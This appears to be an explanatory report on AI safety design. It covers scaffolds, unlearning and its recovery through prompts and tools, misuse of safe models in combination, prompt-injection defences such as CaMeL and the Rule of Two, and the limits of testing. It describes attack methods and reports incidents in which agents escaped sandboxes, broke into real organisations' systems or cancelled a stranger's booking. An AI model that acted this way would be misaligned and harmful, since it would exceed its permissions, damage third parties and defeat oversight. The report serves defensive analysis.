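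Sometimes any forecast would become inaccurate once published. For instance, a government might prevent a food shortage if the forecast probability is above 50 per cent, but fail to prevent it if the forecast is lower. The scaffold would then publish the number closest to the probability of a shortage given that forecast. The predictor also doesn't learn from its errors until the next training run, so its knowledge would go out of date as the world changes.

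### Whether modelling agents creates one

To predict human behaviour, the system has to model people who plan and deceive. Critics worry that such a model could itself become an agent, or that training could produce an internal process with its own goals.

Bengio and colleagues answer that a system can describe an agent without being one. The system learns that a person wrote a threat and has to explain why, but training does not reward it for writing threats itself. If the evidence suggested that a hidden agent was scheming, an honest predictor would report a higher probability of harm, and the guardrail would become stricter. A hidden process aimed at causing harm would have to distort many answers consistently. This would increase the training error, and the predictor would have to be one of the dangerous ones, which are supposedly rare.

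This reply reduces the problem to the assumptions behind the bound. It also leaves open the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which is ensuring that a model's answers reflect what it has learned internally. The Explainer has to put its reasoning into words, and Q checks whether the steps support the conclusion. But Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the network could contain information that never appears in those words. In his 2025 talk, Bengio argued that a sufficiently trained predictor might withhold knowledge but would not be confidently wrong, and that a guardrail can treat uncertainty as danger. When someone asked which part of the plan might fail, he said the meaning of the system's internal statements could drift from what people intend.

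A user can also introduce an agent by asking about one. Even a predictor with no goals can say what an expert chemist would do to make a drug. Fornasiere and colleagues would therefore prevent public users from asking about the behaviour of agents, and use another copy of the system to filter dangerous questions. The safety bound still does not cover harms that require only a single wrong answer, or human misuse, such as an attack that an honest answer about a virus could enable.

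### Whether it can compete

Gwern's argument that agents will replace tools applies to Scientist AI. Bengio and colleagues respond that the predictor can use search engines, databases and simulations through its scaffold, as long as the results serve only to improve the current answer. They also argue that the method should not sacrifice capability, because their form of data preserves everything a language model needs to predict text, but they have not verified this empirically.

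In an April 2026 podcast interview with Rob Wiblin, Bengio said that Scientist AI might be more capable than current models because its training concentrates on what is true. Wiblin doubted this, since AI companies would then have good reason to invest in it. Bengio replied that competition keeps them focused on small improvements to their current methods, and that he had not yet published the mathematics.

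Money is a more concrete obstacle. LawZero had raised about $35 million, while training a model to compete with the best would cost billions. The computation used in the largest training runs has also grown about fourfold a year over the past decade, according to *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026). If that growth continued, a project that took two years to match today's largest run would by then be competing with runs 16 times as large.

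In the nearer term, LawZero aims to sell the idea as a guardrail for other companies' agents. A guardrail only has to estimate the risk of an agent's actions, not do the agent's work, so it might be useful well before it could compete with agents. It would still need to understand what the agent was doing, and an agent much more capable than the guardrail might disguise a harmful plan as a series of harmless steps.

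### Using the predictor inside an agent

The safety case does not show that a Scientist AI predictor would remain part of a passive system. Bengio and colleagues state in their abstract that their guarantees "do not preclude the use of the Predictor as part of an agentic system". A user with a goal could ask how likely each possible action is to achieve it, and carry out the best one. If Q is the predictor and a an action, the resulting agent simply follows

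a* = the action a with the highest Q(goal | do a)

The predictor needs no preferences for this, because the scaffold supplies the goal and the affordances.

Bengio now regards this as an advantage. He told Wiblin that his next step after the guardrail is an agent that chooses actions by their probability of meeting both the user's goal and a safety goal. He believes similar mathematics can support it, but the published bound does not cover such agents or several interacting predictors. He also acknowledged that someone who wanted AI to replace humanity could remove the guardrail or tell the system to fend for itself.

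By Aguirre's definition, an accurate general predictor would not be passive if a short program could turn its forecasts into decisions. LawZero's case concerns the absence of hidden goals. That absence would still be valuable, because an agent whose goals are all written in its scaffold is easier to inspect than one whose goals are encoded in billions of weights. That absence would hold only for the predictor as trained, since anyone with the weights could fine-tune it on the consequences of its answers.

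## What tools, prompts and combinations add to a model

A system can gain abilities without any change to its model's weights. Software can let the model act, a prompt can supply knowledge that the developer removed, and a second model can do the part of a task that the first one can't or won't. A developer who tests the model only by itself will miss these gains.

### From answering to acting

By itself, a language model turns one text into another and keeps nothing from one conversation to the next. A scaffold turns it into an agent by calling it repeatedly. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, describe the scaffold as a go-between that converts events into text for the model and the model's text into actions. A typical loop has five steps:

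1. The scaffold sends the model a text that contains the goal, the available tools and the format for commands.
2. The model replies with some reasoning and a command, such as an instruction to run a program.
3. The scaffold finds the command in the reply and executes it.
4. The scaffold adds the result to the text, perhaps with notes from earlier steps, and calls the model again.
5. The loop stops when the task is finished or the scaffold reaches a limit.

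The model does only what it does in a chat when it runs in this loop. The system can work through a long task because the model takes the result of the previous command into account in each reply.

The software added to a model can be very simple. In *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (Rodionov, 2026), a small script that does no reasoning about the task supervises Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Whenever Codex stops, the script checks whether the task is over and whether Codex has acted since the last check. If the task isn't over, the script resumes the conversation with a reminder of the goal.

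### How much a scaffold adds

It is hard to compare a gain on a mathematics test with a gain on a programming test. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, therefore expressed such gains in training compute. If a model trained with computation C performs as well with an enhancement as a model trained with C′ performs without it, then

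compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

The table shows three techniques that leave the weights alone and for which they could estimate a gain.

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Running cost, compared with the plain model |
|---|---|---|
| Putting a few solved examples in the prompt | over 26 on a set of language tests, lower on others | 5 to 50 times |
| Asking the model to reason step by step | over 9 on many tests | 10 times |
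| Running the model as an agent that can learn from its mistakes | over 10 on a programming test | about 80 times |

Most techniques in the survey had a gain above 5. Those that involved fine-tuning typically added less than 1 per cent to the cost of training. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and often could calculate only a lower bound, so they have little confidence in any single figure. Each gain is also specific to particular tasks.

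Even so, gains of this size matter for thresholds based on training compute. A model trained with 5 × 10^24 operations is below the AI Act's threshold of 10^25. With a tenfold gain in programming, it would program like a model trained with 5 × 10^25. Davidson and colleagues suggest a "safety buffer", applying protective measures before a model reaches the level of capability considered dangerous. They could not determine how large the buffer should be, because it is unclear how much several enhancements can add when combined.

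#### Five scaffolds on one model

*ReCreate* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared five leading open-source scaffolds, all using GPT-4o, on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software issues. The best scaffold solved 147 issues and the other four solved between 102 and 119. Together they solved 184, but only 52 were solved by all five. Testing GPT-4o with the best scaffold alone would have missed 37 issues that the model could solve with another.

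Hao and colleagues attribute those 37 issues to the limits of human-designed scaffolds. Some may reflect luck, because a model's results vary between runs and five runs of one scaffold would also solve more issues than a single run. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), changing the scaffold moved GPT-4o's success rate on 15 tasks by up to 27 percentage points, but single-run variation was about 13 points. For an upper bound, it matters little whether the extra successes come from a new scaffold or another attempt, because an opponent can use both.

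Recent comparisons of coding agents suggest that the choice of scaffold matters much less than the choice of model. *Model or Scaffold?* (2026) examined models and scaffolds that had been tested in several combinations, and attributed 81 per cent of the variation in ability to the model, 14 per cent to the scaffold and 5 per cent to the particular pairing. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) ran three open-weight models in three scaffolds on 642 tasks. The scaffold explained only 0.3 per cent of the variation in outcomes, compared with 2.7 per cent for the model and 32 per cent for the task. The scaffold mainly affected token use. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one scaffold and 2.6 million in another.

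A scaffold that suits a model poorly can hide some of the model's ability. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) found that the small model Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower in one scaffold than in two others, apparently because that scaffold did not let it continue replies that had reached the length limit. The best scaffold for one model was not necessarily the best for another.

These percentages do not show how much a scaffold adds to a bare model, because every system compared had a scaffold. A bare model can suggest a correction to a program, but it can't open the files or run the tests. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite an experiment in which a simple scaffold raised the success rate on an arithmetic puzzle from about 7 per cent to as much as 74 per cent.

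#### Scaffolds for strong models

A sufficiently capable model might organise its own work and not need a specialised scaffold. Rodionov tested this on ARC-AGI-3, whose puzzles come without instructions. The scores below reflect how many levels an agent completed and how efficiently it did so compared with people.

| Model and reasoning setting | General scaffold | General, with an instruction to stop and report difficulties | The same, with automatic restarts | Specialised scaffold |
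|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high | 27.6 | 34.9 | 45.9 | 53.2 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 50.5 | 52.4 | 61.4 | 71.1 |
| GPT-5.6-sol, extra high | 70.8 | 77.3 | 84.6 | 92.2 |
| GPT-5.6-sol, maximum | 89.6 | 91.0 | 93.3 | 97.9 |

The specialised scaffold sorted the model's observations by level and attempt, made the model keep a written account of how the game worked, and restarted the level after a failure. It gave the model no extra rules or solutions. The general agent already had instructions on when to restart and could organise its notes in the same way, yet having a script handle the restarts closed between 34 and 60 per cent of the remaining gap.

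GPT-5.5 in the specialised scaffold slightly outperformed the newer GPT-5.6-sol in the general one at the same reasoning setting, but cost about four times as much. The specialised scaffold's advantage narrowed from 26 points for the weakest configuration to 8 for the strongest, but the strongest had little room to improve, and those 8 points closed about four fifths of its gap to a perfect score. Rodionov could not tell whether the scaffolds helped the model use its information better or only led it to reason more.

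An opponent may not need to be good at designing scaffolds either. Hao and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 study the records of another agent's attempts and rewrite that agent's instructions, tools and memory. After about 20 practice tasks in each area, agents based on GPT-5 mini averaged 66.2 per cent across 13 tests, compared with 60.1 per cent for the best human-designed alternative. When GPT-5 mini did the rewriting, the results were worse than the human designs in most areas.

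### Knowledge that returns through the prompt

Better scaffolds help a model use what it knows, and can also give it knowledge it lacks. *UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) raises this as an objection to the idea of making a model safe by removing knowledge. Suppose a developer removes everything about tigers from a model. The model still knows what cats and stripes are, because it needs those concepts to discuss other animals. A user can explain that a tiger is a big striped cat, and the model can then reason about tigers.

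If M is the original model, M′ the model after unlearning and x a question about the removed topic, the claim is that

M′(explanation + x) ≈ M(x)

The objection applies even to perfect unlearning and to models that never saw the topic. The developer could also remove the underlying concepts, but the model would then get worse at permitted tasks, such as answering questions about zebras. Shumailov and colleagues made this argument without experiments. Results from *Deep Ignorance* later supported it, as the paper's filtered models answered biology questions from abstracts in the prompt.

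The user doesn't have to know the missing facts if the model can search for them. In *Forgotten in Weights, Recovered by Tools*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied unlearning to small open-weight models and then gave them tools such as web search. They scored each reply by how much of the correct answer it contained.

| | Facts about public figures | Content of copyrighted books |
|---|---|---|
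| Original model, no tools | 57.7 | 37.9 |
| After unlearning, no tools | 44.6 | 9.7 |
| After unlearning, with tools | 68.6 | 29.8 |

On public figures, the unlearned model with tools did better than the original model did from memory. Chen and colleagues then trained the models not to look up the forbidden topics. This lowered the score on those topics from 68.6 to 47.5, but the score on neighbouring topics also fell, from 60.6 to 55.8. The extra training resembles refusal training, since the models could still use the tools but became less likely to use them for the forbidden topics. The tests assumed an opponent who controls the prompts and tools but doesn't fine-tune the model, and fine-tuning has easily undone refusal training elsewhere.

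Famous people and published books are especially easy to look up, and a short text may not be enough to teach a model a difficult skill. Removing knowledge from a model can therefore still slow down an opponent who has no good source to put in the prompt.

If unlearning has only hidden the knowledge, the opponent can recover it without an outside source. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) found that, for most of the models it tested, questions requiring several facts in sequence recovered more of the supposedly removed knowledge than direct questions did. This was true of five unlearning methods, including RMU.

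### Narrow systems that are general together

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposed that general intelligence could come from a collection of services instead of a single agent. Each service would do a bounded job, such as translating documents, and some would coordinate the others. One service would develop new services, so the collection could keep expanding to new tasks.

Drexler considers this safer than building one general agent. A translation system may need deep knowledge of physics and history, but it uses that knowledge only to translate. Developers can also test a stable product made for a specific purpose before they release it. But Drexler acknowledges that such services could empower bad actors and make it easier to build dangerous agents.

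A regulator who certifies individual systems as narrow can miss generality that comes from combining them. Suppose ten systems are each perfect in a different one of ten domains and useless in the rest, so each averages 10 per cent. If a program sends every question to the right system, the combination scores 100 per cent, although nobody has improved any of the individual systems.

In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) call a general system of this kind a "patchwork AGI". In their example of a financial report, one agent finds news and company filings, another extracts the figures, a third analyses them with a program, and a coordinating agent assigns the work and writes the report. They warn that general ability could appear suddenly when someone introduces a better coordinator, and that people may not recognise it immediately. They suggest monitoring whether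 groups of agents routinely solve tasks that no member can solve alone.

The coordinator in this example needs considerable generality to understand the request, divide it into parts and combine the results. AlphaFold and a chess program could not coordinate each other. Tomašev and colleagues think a patchwork could also form without a central coordinator if agents could find and buy one another's skills, but those agents would still need to recognise which skills they lacked. Narrow systems are therefore most likely to become general together when a person or a general model coordinates them. A regulator who can't track every combination might do well to concentrate on the coordinators.

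Dividing a task can itself make up for a lack of ability. In *AgentSynth*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2025) created long computer tasks by joining short ones that an agent had already completed one at a time. Other agents, given only a description of the whole task, succeeded 18 per cent of the time at the easiest level and 4 per cent at the hardest. In the original runs, a separate model had supplied each short task in turn, so the agent never had to plan the whole sequence.

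#### Models that are safe only separately

Combinations can also defeat a safeguard that works perfectly. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) paired a strong model that refuses harmful requests with a weak one that accepts them but usually fails. Many harmful tasks have a difficult part that looks harmless and an easy part that looks harmful. The strong model can do the difficult part and the weak model the easy part, so together they can complete the task without the strong model ever producing anything harmful.

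In one test, models had to write programs with deliberate security flaws. Claude 3 Opus never succeeded alone, and Llama 2 70B succeeded in at most about 3 per cent of cases, but together they succeeded in 43 per cent. Mistral 7B, another weak model, succeeded in 24 per cent of cases alone and 50 per cent with Claude 3 Opus. GPT-4 judged the results, so the exact rates are uncertain, but small grading errors could not explain the increase for the first pair.

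Kaunismaa and colleagues exploited a similar gap in their experiments with chemistry answers by fine-tuning the weaker model, but Jones and colleagues did not need to train either model. Success generally increased when they replaced either model with a stronger one, so a model that looks safe today may become more dangerous when someone releases a stronger model to combine with it.

### Why a model's answers do not predict an agent's conduct

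Developers often test a model's tendencies by describing a situation and asking what it would do. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young argue that the answers say little about how an agent built on the same model would behave. They identify four differences:

- **Inputs.** A questionnaire states the morally important facts in a few sentences. An agent may have to notice them among emails, files and messages.
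- **Outputs.** A questionnaire usually offers a few options. An agent can combine many small actions, each of which may look harmless.
- **Interaction.** A questionnaire normally ends after one answer, while an agent responds to the consequences of what it has done.
- **Processing.** A scaffold adds memory and planning, which can change how the model arrives at a decision.

Even small changes in wording can alter a model's answers, so it would be surprising if the answers carried over reliably across all four differences. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young also cite studies in which models refused harmful requests in chat but often carried them out as agents, without any jailbreak. In another experiment they cite, standard training made a misaligned model behave well in conversation but not in agentic tasks.

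They describe this evidence as preliminary and the size of the difference as an open question. A questionnaire might still help predict an agent's behaviour in situations that closely resemble the questions. But a developer would have to show that the answers predict the behaviour, which they badly failed to do in the robot experiments by Bhamidipaty and colleagues.

Testing the model inside one scaffold solves only part of the problem, because other companies can put the same model into scaffolds its developer has never seen. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young expect safety training to have the same weakness, because good behaviour learned in one scaffold may not carry over to another.

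### Which properties belong to the model

The model provides the knowledge stored in its weights and the skill at each step of a task. That skill limits what a scaffold can achieve, so the choice of model usually matters more than the choice between two good scaffolds. The model also determines the forms of input and output. These keep AlphaFold narrow whatever the prompt, although a coordinator can combine it with a language model.

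Access to information and the power to act are properties of the system. So is autonomy, when it means what the system is permitted to do without a person. How long a task the system could finish alone depends on both the model and the scaffold. Generality and capability can be low in every model but high in the system that combines them. It is safest to treat a tendency to refuse or to behave well as a property of the system too, unless tests have shown that it persists across scaffolds.

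A claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability therefore needs to specify its surroundings. Let P(m, s) be the success rate on a dangerous task with model m and surroundings s, which include the scaffold, the tools and any other models. The highest value of P(m, s) is not enough to judge m, because other models in the surroundings might be able to do the task without it. What m adds is

max over s of P(m, s) − max over s of P(without m, s)

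In the experiment with Llama 2 70B, this difference was about 40 percentage points for Claude 3 Opus, even though Claude's own success rate was zero. The first term can rise after testing because other people keep releasing tools and models. The developer of an open-weight model can't control which of these people use with it, but a company that runs the model on its own computers can at least restrict the tools and permissions it provides.

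## Limits enforced outside the model

A company that runs a model on its own computers can limit the system's autonomy without changing the model. An ordinary program can check each command against fixed rules before the scaffold carries it out, and block any command that breaks them. The rules hold however capable the model is, unless it finds a way to act without going through the program.

### Permissions, budgets and approval

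Developers usually combine several kinds of limit:

- a list of allowed tools, so that the scaffold ignores every other command
- read-only access, which lets the system look up records but not change them
- separation from networks, by running the system on a machine that can't reach the internet or the company's other computers
- budgets for money, time or the number of actions
- human approval before certain actions

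Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, surveyed agents that help run computer networks and cloud services. They define each level of autonomy *k* by its permissions:

A_k = (read tools, write tools, gates)

Gates are checks that the agent can't bypass, such as tests of a proposed change or a person's approval. An agent at the bottom level only retrieves information, one at the middle level may draft a change but not apply it, and one at the top level makes changes continuously and verifies the results. An inspector can determine an agent's level from its permissions, without estimating what the model could do. Bilal and colleagues found fairly strong evidence for agents that read and diagnose, but much less for agents that make changes, where failures would do more damage.

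Budgets can limit the total harm from many short tasks, whereas a short time horizon does not. For example, limiting an account to 20 messages a day makes mass fraud impractical. If the scaffold permits at most N actions, and no action can do more than L in damage, the total damage is at most N × L. A developer can set L for payments by capping the size of each payment, but L has no obvious value for a command that runs arbitrary code.

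Fixed rules can work much better than instructions to the model, though they also block legitimate work. In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026), a rule-based gate combined with a sandbox cut the share of successful attacks from 98.3 to 7.7 per cent but wrongly refused 11.1 per cent of legitimate actions. In a separate test that relied on a prompt alone, Claude Opus 5 failed to carry out only 1 of 30 legitimate actions but let through 53 of 59 attempts to bypass the rules. The gate can judge only actions whose structure a developer can list in advance.

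### Rules against combining three powers

Computer security already uses the reasoning behind Aguirre's proposal. Chromium's *The Rule Of 2*, a 2019 guideline for developers of the software behind the Chrome browser, permits at most two of three things in one piece of code: untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege. In an unsafe language, a programming mistake can corrupt the computer's memory. About 125 of the 130 critical flaws publicly known in Chromium in March 2019 clearly involved memory corruption.

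Agents have a similar weakness, called prompt injection. An attacker hides instructions in an email or web page, and a model that reads it may follow them because it can't reliably tell its user's instructions from anyone else's. Simon Willison, the software developer who named the problem, warns in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) against combining three powers that together let an attacker steal data. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the idea to other harmful actions.

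| | Lethal trifecta | Rule of Two |
|---|---|---|
| Input | exposure to untrusted content | processing untrustworthy inputs |
| Access | private data | private data or sensitive systems |
| Effect | sending information out | sending information out or changing anything |
| If a task needs all three | avoid the combination | require human approval or another reliable check |

Meta's example is an assistant that reads a user's inbox and sends replies. A spammer could email it instructions to forward private messages to a stranger. The developer could prevent this by letting the assistant read only email from trusted senders, by keeping it away from real data, or by letting it write only to trusted recipients unless a person has checked the draft. The agent may also change configuration during a session, for example by browsing the internet first and then permanently losing its outside connection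 before it opens internal files.

Both rules are meant to work even if an attacker fools the model. If no channel leads out, private data can't leave, whatever the model has been persuaded to do. This protection is much stronger than a filter that tries to recognise malicious text. *Prompt injection* (Willison, 2025) describes a study in which researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere attacked 12 published defences, adapting their attacks to each one. The attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the defences, although success rates near zero had originally been reported for the majority.

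To be effective, an external limit has to remove the agent's powers, such as its access to tools. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (2026) put an agent in an isolated compartment enforced by an operating-system kernel and tested it on AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection. When the agent could still call every tool, attacks succeeded in 48 per cent of cases, compared with 52 per cent without the compartment.

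#### Criticisms of the rules

Willison points out that the trifecta covers only theft. An agent without access to private data could still delete files on an attacker's orders. He welcomed the Rule of Two for including such actions, but objected that Meta's diagram marked every pair of powers as "safe". An agent that reads hostile text and can change things has only two of these powers, but may still do harm.

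Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that the second power includes access to any system that matters for the user's security. An agent without that power can therefore act only in a sandbox or on systems of little importance. Meta also changed "safe" to "lower risk". The reply answers the objection, but it leaves developers to decide which systems matter. It also covers only harm to the user, so an agent could obey the rule and still harm somebody else.

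The rule also permits an agent with access to sensitive systems and the power to change them if it reads only trusted text. Such an agent could cause a disaster by mistake or while pursuing a goal of its own. Meta acknowledges that the rule does not cover agents' mistakes or excessive privileges. The rule protects against outsiders who take over an agent, whereas Aguirre also worries about what the system might do by itself.

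The ability to send information out is usually the easiest one to remove. In June 2026 OpenAI introduced Lockdown Mode, which restricts ChatGPT's outgoing network requests but does not prevent hidden instructions from affecting its answers. Willison (2026) approves of this because no AI model has to decide whether a request is safe. But he also describes cases where lists of permitted websites failed. The list for Claude Cowork, an Anthropic agent, included Anthropic's own file service, where an attacker could have an account. Salesforce still trusted an expired domain, which researchers registered and used to receive customer data.

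### CaMeL

Cutting off a power completely rules out many useful tasks. CaMeL, which Google DeepMind presented in the 2025 paper *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, lets an agent keep all three but controls how data moves between them. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains the design, which works roughly as follows:

1. A planning model reads the user's request, but none of the untrusted data, and writes a program in a restricted version of Python.
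2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program.
3. If the program needs something from an untrusted text, a second model reads the text and returns a value. This model has no tools, and the planning model doesn't see the value.
4. The interpreter labels every value with its source and with who may read it. A value derived from another inherits its labels.
5. Before each use of a tool, the interpreter compares the labels with a security policy. It then allows the action, blocks it or asks the user.

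Suppose a user asks the agent to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder. An attacker's hidden text might make the second model return the wrong address, but it can't add a step to the program, such as forwarding the whole inbox. The label shows that the address came from an email, so the policy can require the user's approval unless the address is already trusted.

CaMeL's fixed program ensures that untrusted data can only influence which planned branch the agent follows. Its policies, which a developer has to write and maintain, restrict which data may go where.

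#### Results and cost

*Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) gives CaMeL's completion rate on AgentDojo as 67 per cent. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) reports how much CaMeL reduces task performance in teams where one agent delegates work to others. The researchers tested five models, measuring attack rates on an extended AgentDojo and performance losses on a separate set of professional tasks.

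| Protection | Successful attacks, per cent | Loss in task success, points | Loss for the two strongest models, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.9 | – | – |
| CaMeL in each agent | 0.2 | 21.6 | 13.4 |
| Multi-CaMeL | 0.0 | 24.8 | 14.3 |

The few attacks that succeeded against CaMeL all exploited the connection between agents. One agent handled malicious text safely as data but then included it in a request to another agent, whose planning model treated the whole request as trusted. The agents together therefore failed to meet a guarantee that each met individually. Peters-Gill and colleagues designed Multi-CaMeL, which closes this gap by sending instructions and untrusted data separately.

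These losses don't include the effect of security policies, because the team ran CaMeL without any. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that turning the policies on halved CaMeL's usefulness on AgentDojo's banking tasks. CaMeL's benefit is also hard to see in the strongest models, since GPT-5.5 resisted every attack in the extended benchmark without it. But the benchmark's attacks were fixed in advance, and Peters-Gill and colleagues note that adaptive attacks have succeeded against every leading model in a large test. A developer who adds CaMeL to such a model gives up some usefulness for protection against attacks that nobody has yet tried.

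That protection depends on how well the interpreter tracks data, and Garby and colleagues found gaps in CaMeL's tracking. For example, when a secret determines whether a program changes a variable, CaMeL labels the variable only if it changes, although an unchanged variable also reveals something about the secret. They built an alternative with machine-checked proofs about how it tracks data. On the banking tasks, it was about as useful as CaMeL without policies, and it resisted all but 2 of 1,296 attacks.

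CaMeL also treats the user's request as trusted. If the user asks for something harmful, or the planning model makes a serious error, the fixed program carries it out and only the policies can stop it. A system that uses CaMeL can still be highly autonomous, so the guarantee alone does not make it passive.

### Agents that got past their limits

Several incidents in 2026 involved agents that escaped a limit or found that one was missing. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, describe a cybersecurity test at OpenAI in which agents were supposed to be isolated but had access to a software installation service with a limited internet connection. The agents exploited a previously unknown flaw in the service, reached the open internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 700 agents took part. OpenAI staff had noticed unauthorised communication between agents in May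 but did not see its significance, and the tests continued until July.

In three tests of Anthropic's models, the developers told the agents that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the machines connected. The agents broke into the systems of three real organisations. One older model continued after recognising that its target was probably real, while a newer one stopped.

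In a third case, which needed no such skill, an Australian user asked a personal agent whether it could move him up the waiting list for a gym class. The booking system did not check who was allowed to cancel a reservation, so the agent removed the person at the front. It could not restore the reservation when the user objected. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) notes more generally that a valid login does not establish which actions someone has authorised.

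The OpenAI case is the most worrying for anyone who hopes to make a capable model passive through permissions alone. A limit that holds for a weak model may fail for one that can discover new software flaws, as GLM 5.3 did when it compromised Firefox. Small, simple boundaries should last longer. For example, a machine with no connection has no installation service to attack, though it is also less useful. Lu and Bengio recommend adding monitors that receive a one-way copy of an agent's actions, so that the agent can't alter the record or detect the monitoring.

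### Copied weights, wider permissions and routine approval

A permission limit applies only to the deployment that enforces it. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model in a scaffold that lacks the limit, without any fine-tuning. The limit therefore guarantees nothing about an open-weight model that someone else runs. For a closed model, the guarantee lasts only as long as the company keeps the weights secure.

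Limits can also disappear in ordinary use, when users add tools. The Model Context Protocol, a standard that many agents use to connect to tools, makes it easy to combine tools from different suppliers. Willison warns that users can assemble the lethal trifecta this way without noticing. One tool reads private files, another fetches web pages, and any tool that can open a link can send data out. The user would then be running a different system from the one a regulator had approved.

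Human approval is a weaker safeguard when people stop reading what they approve. In a test that Willison describes, only 13.6 per cent of 1,053 paid testers refused a clearly dangerous command, compared with 89 per cent for Claude Code's auto mode, which decides without asking the user. Anthropic made auto mode the default in most plans in August 2026. The change probably makes the product safer, but it replaces a person's decision with an AI system's. Neither human approval nor auto mode clearly meets Aguirre's definition of "passive".

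Even a limit that works perfectly does not apply to people who act on a system's answers. A virology model with no tools can still advise someone who has a laboratory. An attacker can also use the agent to manipulate the user. Tallam and Miller point out that CaMeL does not check the text it displays, so a summary of a document might repeat a hidden instruction to forward the file, and the reader might obey it.

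### Limits built into chips

A limit built into the hardware would still apply if someone copied the model's weights, provided every suitable chip had it. Aguirre proposes enforcing his caps on computation partly through security features in AI chips, similar to those in modern phones. He considers this feasible because only a handful of companies make such chips.

A metered chip would count its operations and, once it had used up its allowance, stop until it received a digitally signed renewal. A rate cap would limit how fast chips can compute together. No single chip comes near Aguirre's limit of 10^20 operations per second. Reaching it would take about 100,000 Nvidia H100s, at roughly 10^15 operations per second each, so the cap would have to restrict how many chips can work together as well as the speed of each. A cluster running at that limit would take 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days,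 to reach his training cap of 10^27 operations.

Some components already exist. The H100 can produce a cryptographic report of its configuration, which lets a remote party check that nobody has altered its firmware. But Aguirre presents the caps themselves as something governments should introduce. Nvidia tried a commercial rate cap in 2021, selling graphics cards that slowed down when they detected cryptocurrency mining, but by 2022 miners had software that restored full speed. A cap on AI chips would need much stronger protection, because those trying to defeat it could include states.

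Chip limits could restrain the training and mass use of very large models, but they would do little to stop people from restoring a removed ability. The longest fine-tuning attack on the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* took about 10^19 operations, a hundred-millionth of Aguirre's training cap.

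## What testing can show about an absent ability

Safeguards outside the model give little protection once someone has copied the weights. A developer who wants to publish a model's weights therefore has to show that the model itself lacks the dangerous ability. The usual evidence is that the model failed a test of that ability. How much a failure shows depends on how many attempts the model had and how well the testers drew out its abilities.

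### The 3/n bound

Suppose a model attempts a dangerous task n times and never succeeds. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound on p is the value at which n failures in a row would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

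p ≈ 3/n

If a model fails a task 1,000 times without a success, the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on its success rate is about 0.3 per cent. Lowering that bound to one in a million takes about 3 million failures in a row.

At a success rate of 0.3 per cent, an opponent who made another 1,000 attempts would have a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Testing that produced no successes is therefore weak evidence that an opponent will fail if they can make as many attempts as the testers did.

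Testers can often afford to ask millions of short questions, since 3 million at one cent each would cost $30,000. Long tasks are far more expensive. GLM 5.3's successful attacks on Firefox cost about $1,000 each, and 3 million attempts at that price would cost $3 billion.

Repeated attempts at the same few tasks are not independent. If testers make 100 attempts at each of ten hacking tasks, they have 1,000 attempts but a sample of only ten tasks. Even if the model fails every time, it might be able to do up to 26 per cent of all such tasks, which is the exact bound for n = 10.

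The bound also depends on real use resembling the test. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, stress that a reliability figure applies to a program in a particular environment, and that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another. Misuse makes the problem worse, because an opponent deliberately looks for prompts that work, while the 3/n bound applies only to someone who chooses prompts the way the testers did.

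### Why testing cannot show very high reliability

Aircraft engineers faced this problem decades ago. A common requirement for civil aircraft is fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that met this requirement would still have about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure in 30 years.

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to test a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. A single copy would run for an average of about 10 billion hours, or more than 1.1 million years, before failing. With 10,000 copies running at once, the expected wait for a single failure would be 114 years.

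Their calculation is less discouraging for systems that rarely receive input but process it quickly. A system that handles one input a month, but processes it in a tenth of a second, would take 16 days to test to the same standard. A model that answers short questions is somewhat like this, because testers can ask it as many questions in a day as one user would ask in years, but an agent that works on a single task for days is not.

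Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion by asking what a tester should believe after t₀ hours without a failure. For a tester who starts with no opinion about the failure rate, they derive

P(no failure in the next t hours) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After a system has run for some time without a failure, its chance of running equally long again without one is only 50 per cent, and its chance of running ten times as long is 9 per cent. Nearly the same formula applies to attempts instead of hours, so after 1,000 failed attacks, the chance that at least one of the next 1,000 will succeed is about 50 per cent.

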